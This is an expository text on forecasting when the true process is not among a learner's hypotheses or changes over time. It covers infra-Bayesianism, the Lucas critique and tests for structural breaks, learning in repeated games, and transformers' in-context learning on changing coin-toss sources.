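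Whatever the first ten tosses were, two members have sequences that match them, one continuing with heads and the other with tails. Each member now favours its own sequence over the fair coin by about 9,000 to 1, so the interval for heads on the next toss runs from below 0.0001 to above 0.9999. That toss refutes one of the two sequences, but two members whose sequences match all eleven tosses then disagree in the same way about the twelfth. The interval therefore never narrows, although each member's total expected squared error is at most $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Discarding members that predicted badly would not narrow it, because the members that keep it wide have predicted best.

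A credal set that includes the prior of every universal machine has the same problem, because for any observed string, some machine has a very short program that outputs that string followed by heads. If the agent includes only machines that can translate each other's programs with at most 50 extra bits, $C$ is at most about $2^{100}$. The interval then closes, but it may take up to 100 more bits of evidence to outweigh the differences between the priors.

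### Hypotheses that leave something open

These intervals close around the truth only if the true process is on the list. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses credal sets differently, to deal with failures of realizability. Each hypothesis is a credal set, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, the hypothesis that every even-numbered toss lands heads contains every probability function that agrees with this, however the odd-numbered tosses behave. The true process only has to belong to one of these sets, even though it may be too complicated to appear on any list.

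A credal set does not give a single expected loss, so the agent judges each policy by its largest expected loss over the set and chooses a policy that minimizes that loss. Suppose the agent may bet at even odds on any toss. Once it has learned the hypothesis about even-numbered tosses, it bets on heads at those tosses and declines to bet on the others. It then wins on half the tosses and never loses, even though its interval for an odd-numbered toss still runs from 0 to 1.

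An ordinary mixture can sometimes learn the predictable part of a sequence too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports a theorem by Tor Lattimore and colleagues about sequences in which a program can predict only some of the outcomes. The probabilities that a normalised version of Solomonoff's predictor assigns to those outcomes converge to 1, even if the sequence as a whole is not computable. Infra-Bayesianism builds such partial knowledge into the hypotheses and is designed to give guarantees about losses instead of forecasts.

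It still needs a weaker form of realizability, in which at least one hypothesis with positive weight contains the true process. The vacuous credal set always meets this condition because it contains every process, but an agent who learns only that hypothesis would never accept a bet.

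## Economic time series, the Lucas critique and forecast breakdown

A mixture predictor converges to the truth if the true process is among its candidates, but this condition is hard to meet in an economy. Households and firms act according to their expectations, which change when a government starts to behave differently. A relation that an economist has estimated very precisely may therefore stop holding once somebody uses it to choose a policy.

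In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave this problem its standard form, now known as the *Lucas critique*. Lucas criticized the large econometric models of the time, which were systems of equations fitted to past data. Economists used them to forecast the next few quarters and to simulate untried policies. In the simulations, a government that accepted permanently higher inflation got permanently lower unemployment. Lucas thought the models were good at short-term forecasting but that the simulations gave no useful information about what the policies would do.

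### The argument

Lucas first claims that the equations in such a model describe people's decisions, such as how much a household spends or when a firm buys a machine. He assumes that people decide as well as they can in their situation. Since most decisions bring their benefits later, the best decision depends on future conditions, particularly future policy. A decision rule that works well for a household under one policy may work badly under another, so when people learn that policy has changed, they change their rules, and the equations change too.

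In symbols, the economy moves from one state $y_t$ to the next according to

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,\varepsilon_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the policy, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock and $\theta$ is the list of parameters that the economist estimates. The policy follows a rule of its own with parameters $\lambda$. A conventional simulation changes $\lambda$ and keeps $\theta$ fixed. Lucas replaces $\theta$ with $\theta(\lambda)$ and says that the economist's real task is to estimate this function.

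His example from consumer spending shows how an estimated equation can depend on expectations that don't appear in it. Suppose a household's income has always varied for a mixture of lasting and passing reasons. When its income rises by 100, it can't tell at first which kind of rise this is, so it increases its spending gradually. With plausible numbers, its spending is about 34 higher in the first year, 53 higher in the second, and eventually 100 higher. An economist who fits an equation to this household will find the same gradual response every time. If the government then announces a permanent supplement of 100 a year, the household knows the rise will last and spends 100 more immediately. The equation fitted the past well, but its prediction for the first year is about 66 too low.

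The argument depends on people noticing the change in policy. If a government changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, Lucas expects people to catch on slowly and in ways that no economist can predict. He therefore thinks that economists can scientifically compare only settled, well-understood rules, and that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

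### A policy that stops persisting

A smaller model makes the arithmetic easy. Let $x_t$ be this quarter's policy, measured from its average, and suppose that a share $\rho$ of it carries over into the next quarter:

$$x_{t+1}=\rho x_t+u_{t+1}.$$

People set their behaviour $y_t$ equal to the policy they expect next quarter, apart from some noise $e_t$, so

$$y_t=E_t[x_{t+1}]+e_t=\rho x_t+e_t .$$

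Both kinds of noise are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. An economist who regresses behaviour on current policy estimates $\rho$, knowingly or not.

With $\rho=0.9$, a hundred quarters of data give a slope near 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.04. Ten thousand quarters reduce the standard error to 0.004. If the government then announces a new rule under which $\rho$ is 0.2, and people believe it, the slope falls to 0.2 at once. The economist with ten thousand quarters of data is no closer to the new slope than the one with a hundred, but is more certain of the old one. If policy is 2 above its average, both economists expect behaviour of about 1.8, while someone who knows the new rule expects 0.4.

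New data take a very long time to outweigh the old data. The old policy was more persistent, so it moved further from its average, and least squares gives more weight to observations far from the average. Each old quarter therefore counts about five times as much as a new one.

| New quarters for each old quarter | Slope estimated from all the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.43 |
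| 30 | 0.30 |

An agent that allows for a change point does much better. If it considers only the slopes 0.9 and 0.2, the evidence for the new slope reaches about 100 to 1 after 18 quarters on average, which is quick by statistical standards but still four and a half years.

The old data also leave open whether people respond to expected policy or respond to current policy out of habit, always by a factor of 0.9. This question matters more than the value of the slope. As long as $\rho$ stays at 0.9, each observation has the same probability under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. The members of a credal set with one member for each hypothesis would agree completely about behaviour under the old rule. On the day of the announcement, their forecasts at $x_t=1$, previously both 0.9, would become 0.2 under the first hypothesis and stay at 0.9 under the second.

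Behaviour under the old rule is evidence about behaviour under the new one only through a prior belief about how the two are related, as with the two coins under partial exchangeability. Lucas wants economic theory to supply that belief.

### Tax credits and inflation

Lucas's calculation for investment tax credits shows that the error can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much such credits raise investment, implicitly assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments often introduce a credit to help firms through a slump, and they want firms to invest quickly, before it ends.

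A firm can buy a machine for $100 with a 10% credit. Its cost of capital is 14% a year, and the machine depreciates by 15% a year. A permanent credit reduces the annual cost of holding the machine by $2.90. If the credit will disappear next year, the saving is $11.40, because the firm buys at a discount and what is left of the machine will then be worth its full price. While there is no credit, firms also have a reason to wait for one. A one-in-five chance of a credit each year adds $1.70 to the cost of buying before it comes. The cost therefore falls by $13.10 when a one-year credit arrives, about 4.5 times the saving from a permanent credit. In the most extreme case Lucas considers, the ratio is about 7. He says a more realistic treatment of delays would probably reduce the 4.5 somewhat, but he still expects the true stimulus to be several times the conventional estimate.

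The case of inflation and output mattered most to the politics of the time. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product before they know the general price level. When their price is higher than they expected, they put it down partly to stronger demand for what they sell, and produce more. Output therefore rises above its trend when inflation exceeds the rate people expected, by

$$\text{output gap}=b\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(\text{inflation}-\text{expected inflation}),$$

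where $\tau^2$ is the variance of relative prices, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general price level around its expected value, and $b$ measures how strongly sellers respond to what they take to be a better price.

Suppose that $b=1$, the two variances are equal and inflation has averaged 2%. The economist finds that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point of extra output, and this relation holds as long as the policy does not change. From this, the economist might infer that 6% inflation would keep output 2% above trend. Once people expect 6%, however, the gain is zero. If the new policy also makes prices more erratic, so that $\sigma^2$ is four times $\tau^2$, the slope of this relation falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

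### Why short-term forecasts survive

Lucas had to explain how models with such a defect could forecast well. He noticed that forecasters behaved as if their parameters changed over time. They rarely used data from before 1947, although more data could only have helped if the parameters were constant. They also re-estimated their equations often, and if an equation had recently predicted too high, they lowered its intercept by the average error.

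All these habits make sense if the parameters drift. Lucas borrowed a model from Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which the parameters follow a random walk, like the drifting quantity in the discussion of change points. Suppose a slope moves each quarter by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. Someone who knew today's slope could forecast next quarter's to within about 0.02. Over 100 quarters the uncertainty grows to 0.2, and it keeps growing without limit. Small errors one quarter ahead are therefore no evidence that the model can describe the distant future.

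Lucas suggested that some of this drift comes from people gradually adapting to changes in policy. In the inflation example, this could mislead an economist. Suppose inflation jumps from 2% to 6% without an announcement, and people close a tenth of the gap between expected and actual inflation every quarter. In the first quarter, output is 2% above trend, as the old relation predicts. After ten quarters it is only 0.7% above trend, and after forty the gain is almost gone. Lucas thought something like this had happened in the United States, where the estimated relations roughly predicted the early phase of the inflation then under way but not the worsening trade-off that followed.

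People don't always adapt slowly enough to keep short-term forecasts accurate. When the government announces that a tax surcharge is temporary, people change their spending habits immediately, so even next quarter's forecast is wrong.

### Looking for constants at a deeper level

Economists responded to the critique by building models whose parameters describe tastes and technology, hoping that these "deep" parameters would not change with policy. In the small model above, suppose people respond to expected policy with strength $a$, so that the slope is $a\rho$. The old data give a slope of 0.9, and the policy record gives $\rho=0.9$, so $a$ must be 1. If the government now announces $\rho=0.2$, the economist can predict a slope of 0.2 before seeing any behaviour under the new rule.

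This is again a judgement of symmetry. The economist now treats quarters alike only after allowing for the policy in force, and assumes that $a$ is the same under every policy. If that is right, old data sharpen forecasts about an untried policy. But the judgement may be wrong, and the economist can't test it with the old data, because they all come from one policy.

Lucas himself mentioned in a footnote that technological change makes production relations drift, and that a random walk probably describes this well. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) proposed testing whether deep parameters are constant, and developed tests for the small models that central banks use. Rudebusch (2002) reports in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* that their later work rejected stability for a model in which people look far ahead. He lists two more rejections, one for an equation describing firms'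 investment decisions and one for a general equilibrium model with explicit optimisation. All three models were of the kind economists had developed in response to the critique.

A rejection doesn't prove that anyone's tastes changed, since a mistaken model can also have unstable parameters. A common mistake is to treat millions of different people as a single decision-maker. Suppose half of all spending comes from households with $a=0.5$ and half from households with $a=1.5$, so the average is 1. If a new policy raises the second group's share to 70%, the average becomes 1.2, although no household's tastes have changed. The model should then have predicted a slope of 0.24 instead of 0.2.

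Another objection is that people never see a change of policy as once and for all. In this argument, which Rudebusch traces to Christopher Sims, people assign probabilities to a range of possible rules, and what looks to an economist like a new rule is one more draw from a distribution they already had in mind. On this view, which works only for rules of a familiar kind, the symmetry holds between regimes instead of quarters, as in the forecasting method of Pesaran and colleagues, and the relations an economist needs to learn include how people hedge against changes of rule.

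### How much it matters in practice

Economists who estimated how the US Federal Reserve sets interest rates generally found that its behaviour changed around 1980. In one set of estimates, it raised its rate by 0.81 percentage points for each point of inflation in 1960–79, but by 1.53 points in 1987–97. If Lucas was right, simple equations that forecast output and inflation from their own past should then have broken down. Rudebusch set out to explain why researchers in several studies had instead found such equations fairly stable.

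To find out whether both findings could be true, Rudebusch simulated economies in which the critique applies by construction. People in them form rational expectations, and the central bank switches from an early rule to a late one. He generated 5,000 histories for every combination of model and rules, each with 120 quarters under each rule. He adjusted some of the estimated rules to keep the simulated economies stable, raising the two responses mentioned above to 1.1 and 2.1. He then fitted backward-looking equations to each history and applied the *Chow test*, which checks whether separate coefficients for the two halves fit the data significantly better than one set for the whole.

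The test should falsely detect a change in 5% of histories when the relation has not changed. In the economies with forward-looking people, where the relation had changed, it typically detected a change in about 6% of histories. The highest rate was 15.8%, even though Rudebusch gave the test the exact date of the change.

So a stable-looking equation is hardly any evidence against the Lucas critique. Rudebusch concludes instead that the critique has little practical importance for policy changes of the size seen in the past. He points out that the coefficients themselves had barely moved. In one of his more forward-looking economies, for example, the coefficients on past inflation summed to between 0.72 and 0.90, depending on the policy rule, a range he considers modest.

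Whether the difference is modest depends on how the equation is used. Over a quarter or two, it has little effect. But if output stays the same and something pushes inflation up by one point every quarter, inflation eventually rises by $1/(1-0.72)$, or 3.6 points, in one case and by 10 points in the other. Lucas objected to this kind of long simulation, and Rudebusch agrees that his results don't cover policy changes outside historical experience. His results also depend on how strongly interest rates affect output. When he roughly doubled that effect, the highest rate of detection rose to 45%.

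Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, had used a different kind of simulated economy and found the critique quantitatively important. He studied tests of *super-exogeneity*, which check whether behavioural relations stay constant when the policy process changes. In samples of realistic size, these tests could not detect that the critique applied. Rudebusch objects that Lindé's economy reproduces actual fluctuations poorly, that its central bank controls the money supply instead of interest rates, and that the relations he tested are no longer of much interest. These are reasons to doubt the size of Lindé's effects, but not his finding that the tests are weak, which Rudebusch's own simulations support.

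Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, traced one cause of the weakness to the usual Chow test's assumption that the random errors in the equations have the same variance throughout. A change in policy also alters that variance, and if the earlier period was much noisier, its errors obscure the evidence for a change in the coefficients. In their simulations, the standard deviation of the errors in the inflation equation fell from 1.55 to 0.65 when the central bank became stricter. Their corrected test rescales each period's data by the size of that period's errors.

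| Simulation | Detection, output equation | Detection, inflation equation |
|---|---|---|
| Rudebusch, highest rates | 16% | 13% |
| Rudebusch, stronger effect of interest rates, highest rates | 45% | 9% |
| Lubik and Surico, usual test | 3% | 9% |
| Lubik and Surico, corrected test | 17% | 45% |
| Lubik and Surico, corrected test, 150 quarters in each period | 12% | 78% |

The correction helps a great deal for inflation but much less for output. Part of the improvement comes from the choice of policies. Under the earlier policy, the central bank raises interest rates by less than the rise in inflation, which allows expectations of inflation to become self-fulfilling and makes the economy much more volatile. When both policies ruled out self-fulfilling expectations, the correction raised the detection rate for inflation only from 10% to 23%.

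Lubik and Surico also applied both tests to US data from 1960 to 2005. The usual test found no break in the equations for output and inflation, while the corrected one found breaks in both and in the equation for interest rates. The estimated break dates are the third quarter of 1980 for interest rates, the second quarter of 1981 for inflation and the second quarter of 1983 for output. These dates fit the change of policy under Paul Volcker, then chair of the Federal Reserve.

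The dates alone can't show that policy was responsible, since the economy may have suffered smaller shocks after 1980. Lubik and Surico simulated this too. Smaller shocks reproduced the fall in volatility but left the persistence of inflation almost unchanged at about 0.3. The change of policy lowered it from 0.69 to 0.29, in line with the marked decline found in other studies. If their model is roughly right, this is evidence that policy was at least part of the cause.

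So the critique has more empirical support than the early tests suggested. Because the tests have low power, an economist who has to decide this year whether a relation still holds will also often get no clear answer from them.

### When forecasts break down

Forecasters usually notice a problem in their errors before they know its cause. A *forecast breakdown* occurs when a model predicts new data systematically worse than it fitted the old data. Some deterioration is normal even if nothing has changed, because fitting adjusts the model to random noise in the sample. With ten estimated coefficients, 100 observations and noise of variance 1, the average squared error is about 0.9 on the data used for fitting and 1.1 on new data, and a test for breakdown has to allow for this gap.

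A forecaster can't tell from the size of their errors how much better an insider who knows the process would do. In the small model, a forecaster who keeps using the slope of 0.9 after it has fallen to 0.2 sees their average squared error rise from 1 to about 1.5, while the insider's stays at 1. If the slope had stayed the same and the variance of the noise had risen by about half, the forecaster's error would have risen just as much, but the insider could have done no better.

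The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the slope falls to 0.2 and the variance of the noise falls from 1 to 0.25 at the same time, as might happen when a steadier policy calms the economy. The forecaster's average squared error drops from 1 to about 0.76, so the old relation seems to work better than before, even though the insider's error is 0.25, about a third as large.

A change in the average is easier to detect than a change in the slope. If forecasts become too low by 0.7 on average, the mean error will typically be four standard errors from zero after about 33 quarters. The fall in the slope adds about the same amount to the squared error, but it makes some forecasts too high and others too low, so the mean error stays near zero. A forecaster who watches only the size of the errors would need about 120 quarters for equally strong evidence. One who checks whether the errors are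 related to policy would need only about 31, but would have to know which variable to check.

Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, also regard changes that leave averages at zero as relatively hard to detect, so they concentrate on shifts in averages. Their method searches the policy equation for individual dates when policy departed from its usual pattern, then tests whether the same dates also need special treatment in the equation for behaviour. If they do, the behavioural relation has shifted along with policy, and estimates from before the shift are an unreliable guide to what people will do next. Nobody has to specify the dates beforehand, but the method can find a shift only after it appears in the data.

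## Opponents that learn and adapt

An opponent in a game can change its behaviour after every move, whereas a government may keep the same policy for years. The opponent may also be predicting the agent while the agent predicts it, so its moves depend partly on what it has learned from the agent's moves.

In a *repeated game*, players choose actions simultaneously in every round, see what everyone chose and collect payoffs. A player's *strategy* is a rule that gives the probabilities of their next action after every possible history of play. The players are in a *Nash equilibrium* if no player could expect to gain by changing only their own strategy.

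### Forecasting from frequencies

In *fictitious play*, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player forecasts the other's next action from the frequencies of their past actions, then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under that forecast. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) interprets this as assuming that the other player draws from the same fixed probabilities every round. According to a working-paper version of *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996), fictitious play with two actions is what an impatient Bayesian player with a beta prior over such fixed probabilities would do. Each player therefore treats the other's actions as exchangeable, although they are not.

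Suppose two friends choose between a library and a café every day, and each wants to be where the other is. Each forecasts from how often the other has been at each place. She starts as though she had seen him once at the library and half a time at the café, and he starts with the reverse. On the first day she goes to the library and he goes to the café. Each then expects the other to return to the same place, so they swap places and miss each other again. They alternate like this forever, and the frequencies and both forecasts approach 1/2, although anyone watching could predict every move.

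Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average payoffs under fictitious play converge to their equilibrium value. Convergence can be extremely slow. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) describes games with $n$ actions in which the error after $t$ rounds falls only at the rate $t^{-1/n}$ if ties are broken unfavourably. With ten actions, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as many rounds.

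Lloyd Shapley found a game in 1964 in which even the frequencies fail to converge. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) gives a version with simple payoffs. Two players, a matcher and a raiser, each choose 1, 2 or 3. The matcher scores a point if the numbers are equal, and the raiser scores a point by choosing the number one higher than the matcher's, counting 1 as one higher than 3. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3.

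The table shows fictitious play when both start with 1 and keep their present number in case of a tie.

| Rounds | Matcher's choice | Raiser's choice | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Matcher |
| 2–3 | 1 | 2 | Raiser |
| 4–7 | 2 | 2 | Matcher |
| 8–14 | 2 | 3 | Raiser |
| 15–26 | 3 | 3 | Matcher |
| 27–45 | 3 | 1 | Raiser |
| 46–74 | 1 | 1 | Matcher |
| 75–118 | 1 | 2 | Raiser |

A player switches only when the opponent's new number has overtaken the opponent's old one in the total count, which takes longer as the counts grow. Each run eventually lasts about 47% longer than the one before. The frequency of each number swings between about 13% and 59% forever.

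In the first 956 rounds, the matcher fails to score 384 times, including 214 rounds in a row. A spectator who always expected the raiser to repeat their last number would have been wrong six times. But if both players predicted each other by the spectator's rule, they would go through the same six pairs of numbers, changing pairs every round, and the rule would be right only half the time.

An agent with stationary credences is certain that frequencies converge, so it gives probability zero to a sequence like the raiser's. The sequence is still easy to predict. A forecaster with a uniform prior over Markov chains soon learns that the raiser usually repeats the last number, and the forecaster's average error tends to zero because the switches become rare.

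*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) reports that play starting near the equilibrium of Shapley's game spirals away from it towards the six-step cycle, and that researchers have found the same cycle under a wide range of learning rules. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) simulated a game from the same family with different payoffs. One player had chosen the three actions 31%, 60% and 9% of the time after 100,000 rounds, and 39%, 6% and 55% of the time after a million. But when he started from 100,000 random pairs of initial beliefs, about a third of the runs came very close to equilibrium. In those runs the players' forecasts approach 1/3 for each action, but the forecasts remain poor because fictitious play still picks a definite action almost every round.

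### Beliefs that include the truth

Players can avoid these failures if they consider strategies that depend on the history. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) study players who know their own payoffs, see all past actions and maximise their expected payoffs, with later rounds counting for less. If each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, then with probability one their forecasts converge to the true probabilities and play comes to resemble that of a Nash equilibrium.

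The players learn to predict for the same reason that a mixture predictor does. An opponent's strategy includes how that opponent learns, so even an opponent who adapts constantly follows one fixed rule from histories to actions. Suppose the matcher gives prior weight 1/1,000 to the hypothesis that the raiser uses fictitious play exactly as shown in the table. If the hypothesis is true, the matcher will guess the raiser's next number wrongly fewer than ten times, however long the game lasts. This guarantee requires realizability, meaning that the matcher's prior gives some weight to the raiser's actual strategy, but it does not require the raiser's moves to be exchangeable or stationary.

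Realizability is harder to achieve when both players learn. Once the matcher recognises that the raiser is using fictitious play, the matcher's best reply is to stop using fictitious play and anticipate the raiser's switches. If the raiser gave weight only to opponents who use fictitious play, the raiser's beliefs now exclude the matcher's actual strategy. For realizability to hold, each player must give some weight to the other's strategy, which is itself a best reply to beliefs about the first player's strategy. Finding a large class of strategies for which this is possible is called the *grain of truth problem*.

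Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class of strategies that contains the best reply to any prior over the class. The strategies are for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in a given round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes a strategy with no fixed round, which defects only after the other player has. The class no longer contains the best reply to every prior if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action.

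### Why the condition is hard to meet

Nachbar (1997) proved that this difficulty arises for most natural classes of strategies. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Suppose each player thinks the opponent always plays heads, always plays tails or tosses a fair coin, and gives all three possibilities positive weight. An optimal plan for each player is to respond to the opponent's first action and then never change.

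If both players show heads in the first round, the matcher plans to play heads forever and the other player switches permanently to tails. After the second round, the matcher has seen both heads and tails, so a fair coin is the only possibility the matcher still considers. The matcher forecasts a 1/2 chance of heads in every later round but sees tails every time. All plans are equally good against a fair coin, so the matcher has no reason to stop playing heads and keeps losing. Any other pair of first actions leaves one player in the same position.

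Adding more strategies does not solve the problem. For any deterministic strategy the matcher follows, the other player can use a slight variation of it that works out the matcher's next action from the history and does the opposite. If the matcher's beliefs allowed for this variation, the matcher would learn to predict it and abandon the original strategy, which loses to it every round. The original strategy can therefore be optimal only if the matcher's beliefs rule the variation out.

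Nachbar's theorem applies to any class of strategies he calls *neutral*. The class must not depend on the payoffs, must treat the players and their actions alike, and must not shrink when a player gains more actions. It must include trivial variations of its members, and for each randomising strategy it must include a deterministic one that always picks an action the original might have picked. Strategies with limited memory form a neutral class, and so do those that a finite program can carry out. In Matching Pennies, no beliefs both let the players learn to predict every pair of strategies in a neutral class and give each player a best reply within that class. The same is true of many other games, though in some only if the players are impatient enough.

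Nachbar claims only that caution alone cannot guarantee that players will predict each other; they may still do so. He generalised the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). Norman replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) that players only need to be able to learn one another's optimal play, not every strategy in the class. He shows that this weaker requirement can be met in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

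Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a stronger conclusion without assuming that players are Bayesian or restricting their beliefs. In their version of Matching Pennies, players bet ice cream cones, milk shakes, cokes and bags of chips, and neither knows how much the other likes each one. The argument is short if players care only about the present round. A rational player randomises only when two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs, which for any forecast requires an exact relation between the player's tastes. There are only countably many histories, so there are only countably many forecasts. If the tastes come from a continuous distribution, the probability that any of these forecasts makes the player indifferent is zero.

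Each player therefore picks one action for certain in every round. If both forecasts were accurate, one player would succeed in matching the other's action and the other would succeed in avoiding a match, which is impossible. When the prizes are worth nearly the same, at least one player's forecast must be wrong by about 1/2 or more in every round. So at least one player's average error cannot tend to zero, and even weak merging fails.

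Foster and Young extend the result to players who care about the future. This version applies to games close to any two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all give every action positive probability, if the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough. For almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other's behavior, whatever learning rules they use, and play never comes close to equilibrium on average.

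The argument assumes perfectly rational players, who randomise only when two actions are exactly equally good. If players also randomise when the actions are almost equally good, two of them could each play heads with probability near 1/2 and forecast each other correctly. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players who are almost rational in this way. They form hypotheses about their opponents' strategies, test them against recent actions and replace those that fail.

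### Agents that can predict one another

Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem for a class that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs over the class. Their construction gives all players access to a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about the probability that a program will output 1, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers 1 or 0 with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, which is consistent with the oracle's answer. The oracle can settle the circular forecasts in Matching Pennies in the same way.

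*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completes the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, which the 2016 paper had not fully covered. Each player plays a best reply to the belief that the others follow a mixture of all the strategies in the class. If the game is computable, play converges with probability one to approximate Nash equilibrium.

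This is consistent with the impossibility results. When the oracle randomises to choose a best reply, the class might not contain a deterministic version of that reply, so the class is not neutral. Foster and Young's theorem allows exceptions for a set of payoffs with probability zero, and the computable payoffs form such a set.

If the players do not know the game, playing best replies may not lead them to an equilibrium, because a player may avoid an action that might be disastrous and never find out that it was safe. Leike and colleagues show that players do converge to an equilibrium if they use *Thompson sampling*, drawing one hypothesis at random from their updated beliefs and acting for a while as though it were true. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that this equilibrium need not be a good one, and could be permanent defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

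Like Solomonoff's predictor, a reflective oracle is not computable, and programs can only approximate it. The players also need the *same* oracle, as Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore start the game with a shared way of settling circular forecasts, which strangers normally lack.

### Opponents that are easier to learn

Many opponents do not try to outguess the agent. If an opponent draws every action from the same fixed probabilities, fictitious play's assumption is correct and its forecasts converge. If the opponent responds only to the agent's last action, the agent can treat the opponent's actions as partially exchangeable, grouped by the agent's preceding action. Ryabko observes that if responses depend on the actions of an agent that explores, they are necessarily non-stationary. The rule that produces the responses may still be fixed.

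If an opponent's reply depends on the agent's last move, an agent that never varies its behaviour learns only half of the opponent's rule. Suppose the agent has cooperated for 50 rounds and the opponent has always cooperated in the next round. With separate uniform priors for the two cases, the agent assigns probability 51/52 to cooperation after it cooperates, but still 1/2 to cooperation after it defects. The agent could test the second case by defecting once. This would do little lasting damage against tit-for-tat, but some opponents would never cooperate again.

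Large populations can also be easier to predict than a single learner. If an agent plays 100 strangers drawn at random from a million, and none of them knows about its earlier games, their opening moves are exchangeable. By Diaconis and Freedman's bound, treating these moves as independent draws with unknown probabilities changes no probability by more than 0.005. But the population may change. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* finds that the cycle in Shapley's game is stable under the *replicator dynamic*, in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common. If the proportions change slowly, recent opponents are still good evidence about the next one, and the agent faces the problem of drift.

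*Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Adaptive Strategies* (2020) identifies two classes of games in which players' strategies converge to the set of equilibria if they continuously adjust towards best replies. In *potential games*, a single quantity rises whenever one player makes a change that benefits them, so a series of such changes cannot return to its starting point. In *dominance-solvable* games, each player can rule out bad actions, then those that become bad once the others have done the same, and so on until each player has only one action left.

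A language model opponent with frozen weights gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text, but it can adapt to the agent's moves within a game because the text includes them. Whole games are exchangeable, even though the moves within them are not, if every game starts with the same instructions, the model keeps no memory between games, and the agent always uses the same strategy. The agent can therefore learn a good deal about how the model adapts from a thousand games.

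When the developer replaces the model, the agent faces a change point, which it can infer from a few surprising games. A published version number would tell the agent when the model changed, but the agent would still have to learn how the new version plays. Games against earlier versions help if the versions resemble one another. If the developer trains each version on games against the agent, the versions may not be exchangeable, because later ones have had more practice.

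## Trained sequence predictors on exchangeable and changing data

*In-context learning* is a language model's ability to adapt to the text it has received without any change in its weights. The way these models are trained gives a reason to expect in-context learning to resemble Bayesian learning, and researchers can measure how closely it does on simple sources.

Suppose we train a neural network to forecast coin tosses. We draw a new coin for every training sequence, then adjust the network's weights to lower its log loss on that sequence. Memorising one coin's bias doesn't help, because the next sequence uses another coin. The network can only learn what the sequences have in common, which is how the biases are distributed.

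Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, point out that the training data therefore come from a mixture $\xi$ of the sources. The expected extra loss of any forecaster $\rho$ on a string $x$, compared with $\xi$, is

$$E_\xi\left[\ln\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}\right]\ge 0,$$

with equality only if $\rho$ and $\xi$ agree. The network with the lowest possible expected loss is thus a mixture predictor whose prior weights are the frequencies of the sources in training. If the biases were uniformly distributed, it would forecast by Laplace's rule.

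A real network can come close to the mixture's forecasts only if it has a memory of the sequence so far, some setting of its weights reproduces those forecasts, and training finds that setting. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* had already applied a similar idea to language models in 2021, treating their training text as a mixture of hidden Markov models.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested the idea on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They trained one on coins with biases of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then gave both the same tosses of coins with biases of 0.2 or 0.8. A Bayesian forecaster loses at most one bit finding out which of two coins is in use, but about 3.3 bits over 256 tosses learning an unknown bias. The first transformer lost 2.293 bits less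 than the second, compared with a difference of 2.290 bits between the corresponding exact Bayesian forecasters.

### Sources that change

Genewein and colleagues trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on sequences of 256 coin tosses in which the coin's bias changed without notice. They used different rules for when the changes occur, and for two of these rules, efficient algorithms can compute the exact Bayesian forecasts. Across 10,000 test sequences, the best network of nearly every kind had a total loss close to the exact forecaster's. When the bias changed at regular intervals, the networks learned the interval and did as well as an algorithm that was given the time of every change.

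The networks had learned the particular rule in their training data. When the researchers tested them with a different rule, a network trained on one of the original rules lost about as much as the exact algorithm for its training rule. All the networks also did worse on sequences longer than those in training.

Later work extends these results beyond coins. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) reports that transformers matched theoretically optimal forecasters on regression problems and dynamical systems that change at an unknown time. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer can achieve the best possible rate of loss when choosing among options whose payoffs change.

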